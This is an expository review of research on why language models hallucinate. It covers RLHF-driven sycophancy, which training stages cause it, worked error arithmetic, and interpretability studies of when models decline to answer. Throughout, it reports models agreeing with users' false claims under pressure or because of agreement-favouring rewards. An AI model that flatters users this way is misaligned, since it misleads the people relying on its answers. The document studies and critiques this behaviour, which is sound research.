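People's preference for agreement was modest overall, and much of it was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the preference was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. The pattern was reversed in Chatbot Arena, at 14.2 points for the valid factual claims and 23.4 for the invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred responses that agreed less with the invalid moral claims.

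These results count against the simple theory that people generally reward flattery. They don't conflict with Sharma and colleagues' regression, which found a similar tendency in HH-RLHF. The data could still cause sycophancy, even if nobody preferred a false answer. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong.

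### When optimisation increases agreement

A reward model's bias towards agreement affects the language model only through training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training makes sycophancy more common. They start from the ideal solution to RLHF, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's score and a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

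Suppose a user states a falsehood and the SFT model agrees with probability *a*. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(*r*/β) over its agreeing responses, and *m*₀ the average over its correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreement is

*a*′ = *a m*₁ / (*a m*₁ + (1 − *a*) *m*₀)

This is higher than *a* exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀, provided *a* is neither 0 nor 1. When β is 0.5 and the SFT model agrees 20 per cent of the time, agreement rises to about 65 per cent if every agreeing response scores 1 point higher, and falls to about 3 per cent if every agreeing response scores 1 point lower. If the SFT model never agrees with the falsehood, agreement stays at zero after training.

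The averages depend heavily on the highest scores, so stronger optimisation can reverse the result. Suppose a tenth of agreeing responses score 3, the rest score −1, and all corrections score 0. Agreeing responses then score lower on average than corrections. Weak optimisation (β = 10) reduces agreement from 20 to about 19 per cent, but strong optimisation (β = 0.5) raises it to 91 per cent, because training favours the few agreeing responses that the reward model scores highest. Sycophancy here results from over-optimisation, whereas in the earlier example the reward favoured agreement from the start.

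Shapira and colleagues also connect the scores to people's choices. For a standard reward model that can represent those choices exactly, the average score favours agreement if

average of log [P(people prefer the agreeing response) / P(people prefer the correction)] > 0

where the average covers all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. A simple majority of pairs isn't enough. If people prefer agreement 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.28 and the reward model favours correction.

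To see how often real reward models favour agreement, researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers then used best-of-*n* sampling on a different model, sycophancy increased with *n* on those prompts and decreased on the others. This supports the theory, but also shows that the reward models discouraged sycophancy on most prompts.

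Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects. Best-of-*n* sampling with Claude 2's reward model made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their misattributions of poems. Adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the reward model's prompt reduced sycophancy further, so the original reward model gave truth less weight than it could have. But Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated misattributions more often as its reinforcement learning progressed.

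Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy is β log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example where every agreeing response scored 1 point higher, the penalty is 1 point. They haven't tested the method in training, and it needs a reliable way to recognise both false claims and agreement with them. Even if applied without errors, a penalty of this size would only keep sycophancy at the SFT model's rate.

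### Which training stage it comes from

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages probably contribute too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage. They used three tests:

- a version of SycEval, scored as the share of challenges to a right answer after which the model gave a wrong one
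- an opinion test, in which users describe themselves and their views before asking what the model thinks (50 per cent is neutral)
- ELEPHANT, which measures whether advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
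| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Every model's score after SFT was at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and the average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points. Preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models.

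Supervised fine-tuning seems to cause much of models' tendency to validate users and agree with their opinions. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect in 2023, when instruction tuning made an 8-billion-parameter model repeat users' opinions 26 per cent more often. They suggested that the training examples don't teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

Only the SycEval results directly concern false answers, and in those results the base models had the highest rates, from 59 to 78 per cent. These numbers may exaggerate how much base models defer to people. Yang and colleagues gave the base models a transcript that contained the objection and ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which made a changed answer a natural continuation. In other trials, a note before the question stated the wrong answer as a fact. A model that predicts text could follow either cue without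 any tendency to please a user. Each checkpoint's rate also covers only the questions it first answered correctly, so the base and later models were compared on slightly different sets of questions.

Despite the fall from base to SFT, SFT itself more than doubled SmolLM3's SycEval rate. The developers trained the model on reasoning data before SFT, and its rate after that stage was only 24.5 per cent.

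The comparisons between SFT and later stages are more reliable because those checkpoints all received the questions as ordinary chat messages. Every challenge named a wrong answer. This avoids the inconsistency that Gupta and colleagues found in the original SycEval, but it probably raises the rates.

OLMo 3 became more sycophantic again in its last training stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its SycEval rate rose by 4.1 points and its opinion score by 11.7. A preference for agreeable answers doesn't readily explain this increase. Tülu 3 went through a similar stage and its scores changed by no more than 1.5 points on any test, so the method doesn't always have this effect.

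Yang and colleagues looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activations when it agreed and disagreed with users' opinions, and used the difference to score training examples for sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all used for SFT.

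This is only suggestive, because one preference comparison may affect a model more than one SFT example. The scoring method was also based on opinions, so it may not detect a tendency to abandon facts. In all three families, the preferred responses in the preference data scored higher on average than the rejected ones. The preference data therefore did push towards agreement, as Sharma and colleagues would have predicted, but the effect on behaviour was small and inconsistent.

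The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Their developers also trained them directly on pairs of responses, without reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. The study therefore doesn't test the kind of training that OpenAI blamed for the GPT-4o update, or the strong optimisation in Shapira and colleagues' theory.

A more serious difficulty is that leading AI models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data. If human preferences made those models sycophantic, the smaller models could have learned sycophancy from them during SFT. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem but can't settle it, because the leading models' training data are not public. A better test would fine-tune one copy of a base model on responses written by people and another on a preference-trained model's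 responses to the same prompts. If only the second copy became sycophantic, the cause would be the human preferences used to train the model that wrote its responses.

### A separate cause or an effect of the others

Sycophancy causes some false answers. When a model rejects 1 + 1 = 956446 but then accepts it because the user, a professor, agrees with it, only the user's stated view has changed. Sycophancy can't explain a false answer to a neutral question, such as an invented birthday for a retired teacher when the user hasn't suggested a date.

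Sycophancy is also partly an effect of how developers train models. Base models tend to continue text in line with what it already says. This is accurate imitation, and it can happen even if the corpus contains no false statements. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can then teach a model to go along with users, and preference training can strengthen this tendency if the reward favours agreement. Over-optimisation can cause this, but a reward that favours agreement from the start would have the same effect without it. Distributional shift may contribute too, if a reward model learns to favour agreement from data in which users are mostly right and is then applied where they are wrong more often.

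Information in the prompt can also make a model more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

Developers can still treat sycophancy separately. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion, and all but the smallest model then rejected false sums almost every time, whatever the user believed. They had to remove claims that the model couldn't classify as true or false without the user's opinion. Without that step, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically, presumably because a model can't learn to put the truth before the user's opinion if it can't identify the truth.

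## How the causes combine

A model that can't tell whether a claim is true has little basis for disagreeing with a user who believes it. Gaps left by pretraining can therefore increase the harm that sycophancy does later. In general, one cause of hallucination can produce another or change the size of its effect, and several causes can each be enough to produce the same error.

One cause can produce another. For example, over-optimisation can produce sycophancy if a reward model gives its highest scores to a few very persuasive, agreeable replies. In that case, listing the two causes separately counts the same effect twice. Distributional shift can in turn lead to over-optimisation, because reward models are less reliable on responses unlike those they were trained on.

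*One cause changes the size of another's effect.* Suppose a user's insistence that someone was born in 1921 multiplies the odds of that answer by ten. If contradictory training data left the model split evenly between 1912 and 1921, the probability of 1921 rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If clean data left only a 1 per cent chance of 1921, the same insistence raises it to 9 per cent. The noise makes the effect of the user's insistence about five times as large in percentage points. At the extreme, neither cause has any effect alone. In Hu and colleagues' theory of the car wash question, the error requires both a strong association in the training text and a prompt that departs from it.

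A hallucination can have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a model has learned the myth that people use ten per cent of their brains, and also tends to agree with users. When a user states the myth, the model repeats it. Correcting only the training data or removing only the sycophancy would not change the answer, because the other cause would still produce it. Researchers who removed one cause at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

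### A worked example

Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, has learned a falsehood for 50 and lacks the other 250. Assume that it always states what it has learned and that every guess is wrong. If it abstains on a share *a* of the questions it lacks, then

errors = 50 + 250 × (1 − *a*)

Now suppose developers delete the false text, so that the 50 falsehoods become gaps.

| | Abstains on 60% of gaps | Abstains on 10% of gaps |
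|---|---|---|
| Errors with the original data | 150 | 275 |
| Errors after deleting the false text | 120 | 270 |
| Errors removed | 30 | 5 |

The same data cleaning removes six times as many errors from the model that abstains more, because the other model guesses in most cases where it used to repeat a learned falsehood.

The 275 errors cannot be divided into fixed shares for bad data and guessing, because the number of errors each fix removes depends on which is applied first. If developers clean the data first, cleaning removes 5 errors, and raising abstention to 60 per cent then removes 150. If they raise abstention first, that removes 125, and cleaning then removes 30. Either way, 120 errors remain. Averaging the two orders credits cleaning with 17.5 errors, but this is only a convention for dividing the credit.

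How the data is cleaned also matters. Replacing the false text with true text, as in the corrected bushfire posts, would remove all 50 errors at either abstention rate.

If users then challenge every answer and the model abandons 10 per cent of its 700 correct answers, this adds 70 errors. With the corrected data, the model would give 750 correct answers, and the challenges would add 75 errors. Correcting the data would therefore remove 45 errors instead of 50, because the model would have more correct answers to abandon.

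### User pressure on questions a model can't answer

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured how the effect of user pressure depends on what a model can work out. They asked eight models 200 questions without reasoning, then had a scripted user push a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion three times. Twelve logic puzzles each came with two questions. A single clue ruled out the user's wrong answer to one question, while the other required a model to combine at least 4 to 16 clues.

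The models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4 per cent of conversations about the easily checked questions and 29.7 per cent of those about the harder ones. On the harder questions, they gave in 35.5 per cent of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5 per cent when they could. The researchers judged whether a model could solve a puzzle from its first answers in other conversations about the same question. Two models retested with maximum reasoning never gave in on these puzzles.

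Most of the 35.5 per cent is probably not extra hallucination. A model counted as unable to solve a puzzle if at most a fifth of its first answers were right, so the user will often have replaced one wrong answer with another. The 3.5 per cent corresponds more closely to the 70 added errors in the worked example.

The study also estimated how well the kind of question, the language model and the user's tactic predicted whether the model gave in. The full statistical model scored 0.523 on McFadden's R², a measure of fit on which 0 means that the predictors don't help. Removing the kind of question lowered the score by 0.485, removing the language model by 0.139, and removing the tactic by 0.009. These drops add up to more than the full score because removing a factor also removes its interactions with the others, so the sum counts those interactions more than once. Models endorsed users' personal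 choices in 77.0 per cent of conversations, compared with 1.3 per cent for wrong answers about well-established facts, so a different mix of questions, such as one without personal choices, could have given quite different numbers.

*Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user's stance from the effect of the answer the user names, and found that for short factual answers, the named answer accounted for almost all of the influence on the model's response. This supports the suspicion, raised by Gupta and colleagues' results, that some apparent deference is only reuse of text from the prompt.

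If so, reducing sycophancy could cause other errors. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that reducing sycophancy makes models less responsive to context in general, unless developers explicitly decide how much weight to give a user's statements. A less responsive model might also ignore a document that correctly contradicts what it learned in training.

### Whether data create errors or amplify them

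Some researchers argue that a model's structure creates hallucinations and that bad data only make them worse. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested part of this account by comparing two families of base models, Pythia and Mamba, trained on the same text. The comparison used five pairs of similar size, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia uses attention to directly access any earlier token, whereas Mamba stores earlier text in a compressed running state.

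The largest Pythia and Mamba models each recalled only 3 of 200 obscure facts, although scores this low could hide a difference between them. The researchers then planted a falsehood, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements in a prompt. Pythia repeated the falsehood 650 times out of 666 and Mamba 566 times. The gap also appeared in the three next-largest pairs, and it remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models had answered correctly without the added text. Mamba could usually report a planted true fact that it had not recalled on its own, so it had not simply failed to process the text.

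Sadi and colleagues conclude that defects come from the data and that the network's components determine what happens to them. This is reasonable for false text in a prompt. However, they acknowledge that they never varied the training data, so their study offers little evidence about training-data noise. The prompts also included worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text. A model that answered "Sydney" was therefore faithful to its source, as instructed, even though the answer was false.

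Mamba's results also varied a lot between model sizes. With longer texts, the 1.4-billion-parameter version repeated 29.4 per cent of the falsehoods and the 2.8-billion-parameter version repeated 76.3 per cent. That difference is larger than the one between Mamba and Pythia at the larger size, so something besides architecture matters.

The question of whether data create or amplify errors may not have a general answer. If an error needs both a defect and a model that passes it on, then

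errors = (number of defects) × (chance that a defect reaches the output)

and halving either factor halves the errors. For training data, Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment is more direct evidence. Models rarely asserted the arson arrests unless they had trained on the false posts, so the data did more than amplify an existing error.

In their other experiment, on snowballing, Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers, from three chat models, in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They then replaced the wrong fact and let the model continue. With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. But a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked separately. Unlike GPT-4 when it gave false factors of 9,677, these models mostly lacked the knowledge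 to recognise their mistakes. Some of the improvement may also have come from selecting answers in which further claims had followed an error, since almost any change to them might have led to fewer errors.

### Confusing fluency with accuracy

In the theory of *Epistemic Traps*, a language model confuses fluency with accuracy, so its estimated success rates for fluent falsehoods and truthful answers always add up to 1. Let *p*ₜ be the chance that a truthful answer earns a reward, *p*_f the chance that a fluent falsehood does, and *f* the share of the model's answers that are fluent falsehoods. The model's estimate of how often falsehoods succeed settles at

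θ = *f p*_f + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*ₜ)

It therefore prefers falsehoods whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose truthful answers earn a reward 80 per cent of the time and falsehoods 70 per cent. A learner that estimated the two rates separately would choose the truth, but in the theory the outcome depends on the starting point. If 90 per cent of the model's answers are falsehoods, θ is 0.65 and it keeps producing them. If 10 per cent are, θ is 0.25 and it moves to the truth. A model that learned to fabricate in earlier training could therefore continue even when the reward favours the truth. Truthfulness is the only stable outcome if *p*ₜ is above 0.5 and *p*_f is below it, whereas a learner without the confusion needs only *p*ₜ > *p*_f. If both are below 0.5, the theory predicts that the model will keep switching between truth and falsehood.

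The weak point is the assumption that a language model holds beliefs about its reward. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't require the network to estimate how often each kind of answer succeeds. With only two possible answers and no KL penalty, the average push on the log-odds of the falsehood is proportional to

*f*(1 − *f*)(*p*_f − *p*ₜ)

This is negative whenever the truth gets the higher reward, unless *f* is 0 or 1. With rewards of 80 and 70 per cent, training would therefore move the model towards the truth from either starting point, though very slowly if the model almost always fabricated at first. Real networks might behave more like the theory if rewarding one fluent falsehood made others more likely, but the paper doesn't show this.

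The paper's experiments don't settle the matter, because they involved no training. Each of six models received a prompt to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by either agreeing with a mistaken user or correcting them. The prompt also listed up to ten recent choices and their rewards. The models' choices broadly matched the theory, but much of the pattern could also come from a simpler rule of repeating a choice after a reward and switching after a failure. A model following that rule would persist when both choices usually succeed and switch often when both usually fail. The experiments also tested only agreement with users, and the paper extends the results to fluent falsehoods by analogy.

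Researchers could test the theory by training two copies of a model with rewards of 80 and 70 per cent, one starting with 10 per cent falsehoods and the other with 90. The theory predicts that the copies will end up behaving differently, while the standard calculation predicts that both will move towards the truth.

### Blaming the prompt or the model

Anh-Hoang and colleagues tried to attribute hallucinations to either the prompt or the model. Across five open models, vague prompts produced hallucinations 38.3 per cent of the time and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning 18.1 per cent. The researchers called Llama 2's errors "prompt-dominant" and DeepSeek's "model-dominant", although DeepSeek had the lowest overall rate. Their labels depend on how much rates vary, so a model can be "model-dominant" because it is better than the others. One of their vague prompts also says that the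 user thinks Geneva is the Swiss capital, which mixes sycophancy with unclear wording. (The paper's figures need some caution in any case, since it gives results for GPT-4 but also says that it didn't evaluate it.)

They also propose a score for how prompts and models interact. Suppose each hallucination rate is the sum of an overall average, a prompt effect, a model effect and a remainder *c* for that particular combination. Over a complete table, the other terms cancel and

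score = (average of *c*²) / (a positive scaling factor)

The score can never be negative, and it rises as much when a combination unexpectedly reduces hallucination as when a combination unexpectedly increases it. The researchers still interpret a positive score as a sign that some combinations amplify hallucination.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 open models on 270 impossible coding requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. The models fabricated something in 54 per cent of responses. The choice of request explained 34 per cent of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of model 15 per cent. The rest is a mixture of chance and interactions between model and request, which can't be separated because each model answered each request only once.

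Some interaction is clear from the averages, however, because larger models help more with some requests than with others. On theoretically impossible tasks, the fabrication rate was 84 per cent for the smallest models and 32 per cent for the largest. For nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, it was 100 per cent for the smallest and 85 per cent for the largest.

In such studies, "the prompt" can mean the question asked or its wording. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote academic papers. Models invented authors less often for papers with more citations, while rewording the question changed the average rates by at most 1.4 percentage points. How widely known the fact was seems to have mattered much more than the wording, although citations are only a rough guide to how often the training text named the authors.

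A model's average accuracy can stay stable while many of its individual answers change. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older models on multiple-choice questions. When they shuffled the options in a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat stayed about 35 per cent accurate but changed its answer to about 60 per cent of the questions. This suggests guessing, as in the example of Adam Kalai's birthday. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, which suggests that the models had learned misconceptions.

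This evidence isn't conclusive. For TruthfulQA, the researchers shuffled the worked examples instead of the answer options, and this may have disturbed the models less. A persistent error can also be a guess that later training has made consistent. On one medical question, Llama 3 8B chose different answers when the order of the options changed, while its fine-tuned version kept choosing the same wrong drug.

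A more informative approach is to establish first whether a model has the knowledge to answer a question, and then vary the prompt. *HACK* (2025) does this with typos, personas and other changes, to study errors that models make despite having that knowledge.

### What a factorial experiment would require

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors. Two levels of each of the four causes would give 16 combinations, but researchers wouldn't need to train a separate model for each. They could:

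1. pretrain three models on a clean corpus and three on one with a known share of falsehoods about invented people
2. train a copy of each model with a reward that favours agreement and another copy with one that doesn't, giving 12 preference-training runs
3. save checkpoints throughout those runs, to vary the amount of optimisation
4. ask each checkpoint the same questions in familiar and unfamiliar forms, with and without a user's false suggestion, and let it abstain

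Because the people are invented, researchers would know which facts were correct, wrong or missing in each model's training data. Sycophancy is harder to control because it is a behaviour, and researchers can vary only the reward that encourages it and the suggestion that triggers it.

Interactions are also hard to detect. In the worked example, cleaning removed 30 errors per 1,000 questions at one abstention rate and 5 at the other, so the interaction was 2.5 percentage points. If each of the four conditions used a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the interaction would also be about 2.5 points, so chance could easily produce or hide an effect of this size. Using 4,000 questions per condition would halve the standard error, and asking the same questions in every condition would probably reduce it further. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty.

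The researchers would also have to choose whether to compare odds or error rates. The user who insisted on 1921 multiplied the odds of an error by ten whether the data were clean or contradictory, so comparing odds would show no interaction. The error rate rose by 8 points in one case and 41 in the other, so comparing error rates would show a large interaction. The error rate is more relevant to someone who relies on the answers.

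No published experiment seems to have varied all four causes together. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested combinations of questions, models and kinds of pressure, but did not vary training. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) varied both the share of false answers in the training data and how concentrated they were. Confident errors increased faster with the share of false answers when those answers were concentrated, which fits Krestnikov's finding that scattered errors partly cancel out.

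A smaller experiment could reuse Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire models without further training. Researchers could ask each model about the fires, both with and without a user asserting that the arson arrests happened, to test training-data noise and sycophancy in combination.

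## What the broad causes leave unexplained about a single answer

Even an experiment that varied all four causes would produce error rates, such as the bushfire models' 15 false answers in 36. It wouldn't explain why a model gave one particular false answer. The argument for looking inside the network has five steps:

1. The broad causes predict how often a model errs over many questions, but not which answers will be false.
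2. The same model, with the same training, can answer one obscure question falsely and decline another.
3. Models sometimes err on questions they can answer, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.
4. An internal account would show what differs when a model errs, and where to intervene.
5. The individual neuron is a suitable unit for that account.

The best-supported claim is that models err on questions they can answer. The claim about neurons is the most disputed, and it doesn't follow from the others, because an explanation of the model's internals could use units larger than neurons.

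### Which answers the broad causes predict

The singleton bound gives only a minimum error rate. It might imply that a base model gets at least 18 birthdays in 100 wrong, but not whose. Other causes let us predict specific errors. If we know how often the ten-per-cent myth appears in the training text, we can predict which question a model will get wrong and what wrong answer it will give. When the cause is sycophancy, we can predict that the false answer will be the one the user favours. Broad causes are therefore limited to predicting rates mainly when a model is guessing about obscure facts.

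If a model gives all 365 dates the same probability, the software picks one at random, so nothing in the network explains why the answer was 3 July and not 15 June. The network's activity could still explain why the model gave a date instead of declining to answer.

### Guessing at one question and declining another

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

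Haiku had the same training when it answered both questions, but its training text covered the two researchers differently. Karpathy's name probably appears much more often, and fine-tuning may have taught the model to decline mainly when a name is unfamiliar. Document counts might therefore predict the difference between the answers without anyone examining the network. Researchers could count how often each name appears, and how often it appears beside the title of one of that person's papers. If models invented papers mostly for people whose names are common but whose paper titles are rare, the counts would explain much of the pattern.

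### Errors on questions the model can answer

*HACK* provides direct evidence that models make mistakes despite having the right answer. The researchers asked three open models trivia questions and collected six answers to each question, the most likely one and five random samples. They counted a question as known if all six answers were right, which was true of about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in a harder set, Natural Questions.

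They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts included an instruction to be accurate. Others contained a story, with spelling mistakes, about a weaker student called Bob who needs only half marks to pass. The table shows how often the models got the known questions wrong with these prompts.

| Model | TriviaQA, told to be accurate | TriviaQA, Bob story | Natural Questions, told to be accurate | Natural Questions, Bob story |
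|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Llama, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The instruction may not have caused the change. The first test gave the models three worked examples and the later prompts gave only one, and that difference could have changed some answers.

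Six right answers also don't guarantee firm knowledge. The sampling method favoured likely answers by, in effect, squaring each probability and rescaling. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 70 per cent and a single wrong answer 30 per cent, each sample is right 84 per cent of the time, and all six are right 36 per cent of the time. Such a model only moderately favours the right answer, and a small change of prompt could make it favour the wrong one.

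To check their classification, the researchers steered the models by adding a fixed adjustment to their internal activity. The adjustment was the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers, and it was added at 48 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7 per cent of those on questions the model had got wrong all six times. Since steering adds no facts from outside, the gap is good evidence that the models contained more of the answers to the known questions, although most errors on those questions remained.

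Models that know the same facts usually get different ones wrong. When three models were compared in pairs on questions that both models knew, both failed on only 9 to 16 per cent of the questions that at least one got wrong. If each model erred at random on a tenth of the questions, the overlap would be about 5 per cent, so some questions are riskier for every model. But most of these errors depend on the particular model, and broad causes that apply to all three don't explain why.

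A user's opinion can also keep a model from giving the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to academic multiple-choice questions. Seven models of similar size agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average. This figure includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, and a model guessing at random among four options would agree 25 per cent of the time. The user's claims of expertise changed each model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Models agreed more often with an opinion the user stated as their own than with one the user attributed to someone else.

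To find where the opinion took effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used the logit lens, which shows what the network would answer if it stopped after a given layer. They scored each option by

score = (option's logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

where a logit is the network's raw score for an option before conversion to a probability. In the first ten layers, the right answer and the user's answer scored about the same. Without the opinion, the right answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19. With it, the user's answer did. Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, but their measurements suggest that the opinion stops a preference for the right answer from forming, rather than reversing one that has already formed.

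They also copied the network's activity at layer 32 from runs without the opinion into runs with it, which reduced Llama's agreement by 36 per cent. Copying in the other direction made the model agree with wrong answers when no user had stated an opinion. These results are weak evidence of where sycophancy begins, because layer 32 is the last layer, and swapping the activity there is almost the same as swapping the answers.

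### Catching and tracing errors from outside

It is often possible to flag a single false answer without looking inside the network. The simplest method is to ask again and compare the answers, as in Kalai and colleagues' check. Semantic entropy is a more refined version that groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as the same answer. For *C* different meanings, each with probability *p*(*cᵢ*), *HACK* calculates it as

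semantic entropy ≈ −(1/*C*) × Σ log *p*(*cᵢ*)

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each date had an estimated probability of one-third, so the entropy was log 3, or about 1.1. If it had given the same date three times, the entropy would have been zero.

These methods miss errors that a model makes consistently. *HACK* measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors on known questions had a certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Fine-tuning on instructions made the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors began with a token whose probability was at least 0.5, and after fine-tuning about a fifth began with a token whose probability was at least 0.9.

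Methods that abstain when certainty is low worked well on errors in general but much less well on these confident errors. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity did nearly as well on the confident errors as on the rest. Internal evidence is therefore more useful for catching the errors that repeated questions are most likely to miss. But like semantic entropy, the classifier doesn't explain the errors.

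Tracing an answer to training documents can explain some single errors without reference to neurons. If a model says that police arrested more than 180 arsonists, researchers can search the corpus for posts that contain the claim. To confirm that the posts caused the answer, they could train a copy of the model without them, as Kandpal and colleagues did with the documents behind correct answers. Retraining takes a lot of compute and requires access to the training data. Tracing also works better for copied falsehoods than for guesses. No document gives the retired teacher's birthday as 3 July, and the absence of her real birthday explains why the model didn't learn it but not why it answered anyway.

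### What an internal account adds

Lindsey and colleagues tried to explain why Haiku sometimes answers anyway. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons with 30 million "features", each intended to represent one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced a given answer, and tested the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model. A circuit is a set of connected components that produces a behaviour.

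They found that Haiku declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it:

- Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name. This suppressed the "can't answer" features, and it said basketball.
- Asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, it apologised and said it had no record of him. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
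- Asked for a paper by Karpathy, it had some of the "known answer" features active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, it declined.

The Karpathy error therefore seems to arise because Haiku treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer. This explanation is more specific than any of the broad causes but still incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

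In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. They classed a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for directions (patterns across the list of numbers that represents a token) that were active for only one class. One direction was active for "12 Angry Men" and another for the invented "20 Angry Men".

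Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things. Removing that direction from the network made the model decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" direction had only a slight effect, although in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

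The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by making later attention heads attend less to a name. These heads normally retrieve facts about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning reused a mechanism from pretraining to teach the model when to decline.

A different direction in the chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B helped predict errors among the questions the model did answer. It was more active on a randomly chosen wrong answer than on a randomly chosen right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This would be useful in a detector, but it leaves many individual errors unexplained.

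A training cause and an internal mechanism explain different parts of the same error. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku plain text to continue, without the chat format, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. Pretraining explains this, because the name of a sport usually follows such words. Fine-tuning explains why the assistant declines by default. The features explain why that default failed for Karpathy but not for Batson. They don't explain why training connected declining to an unfamiliar name instead of to a missing fact. Perhaps unfamiliar names and missing facts usually occurred together in the fine-tuning data.

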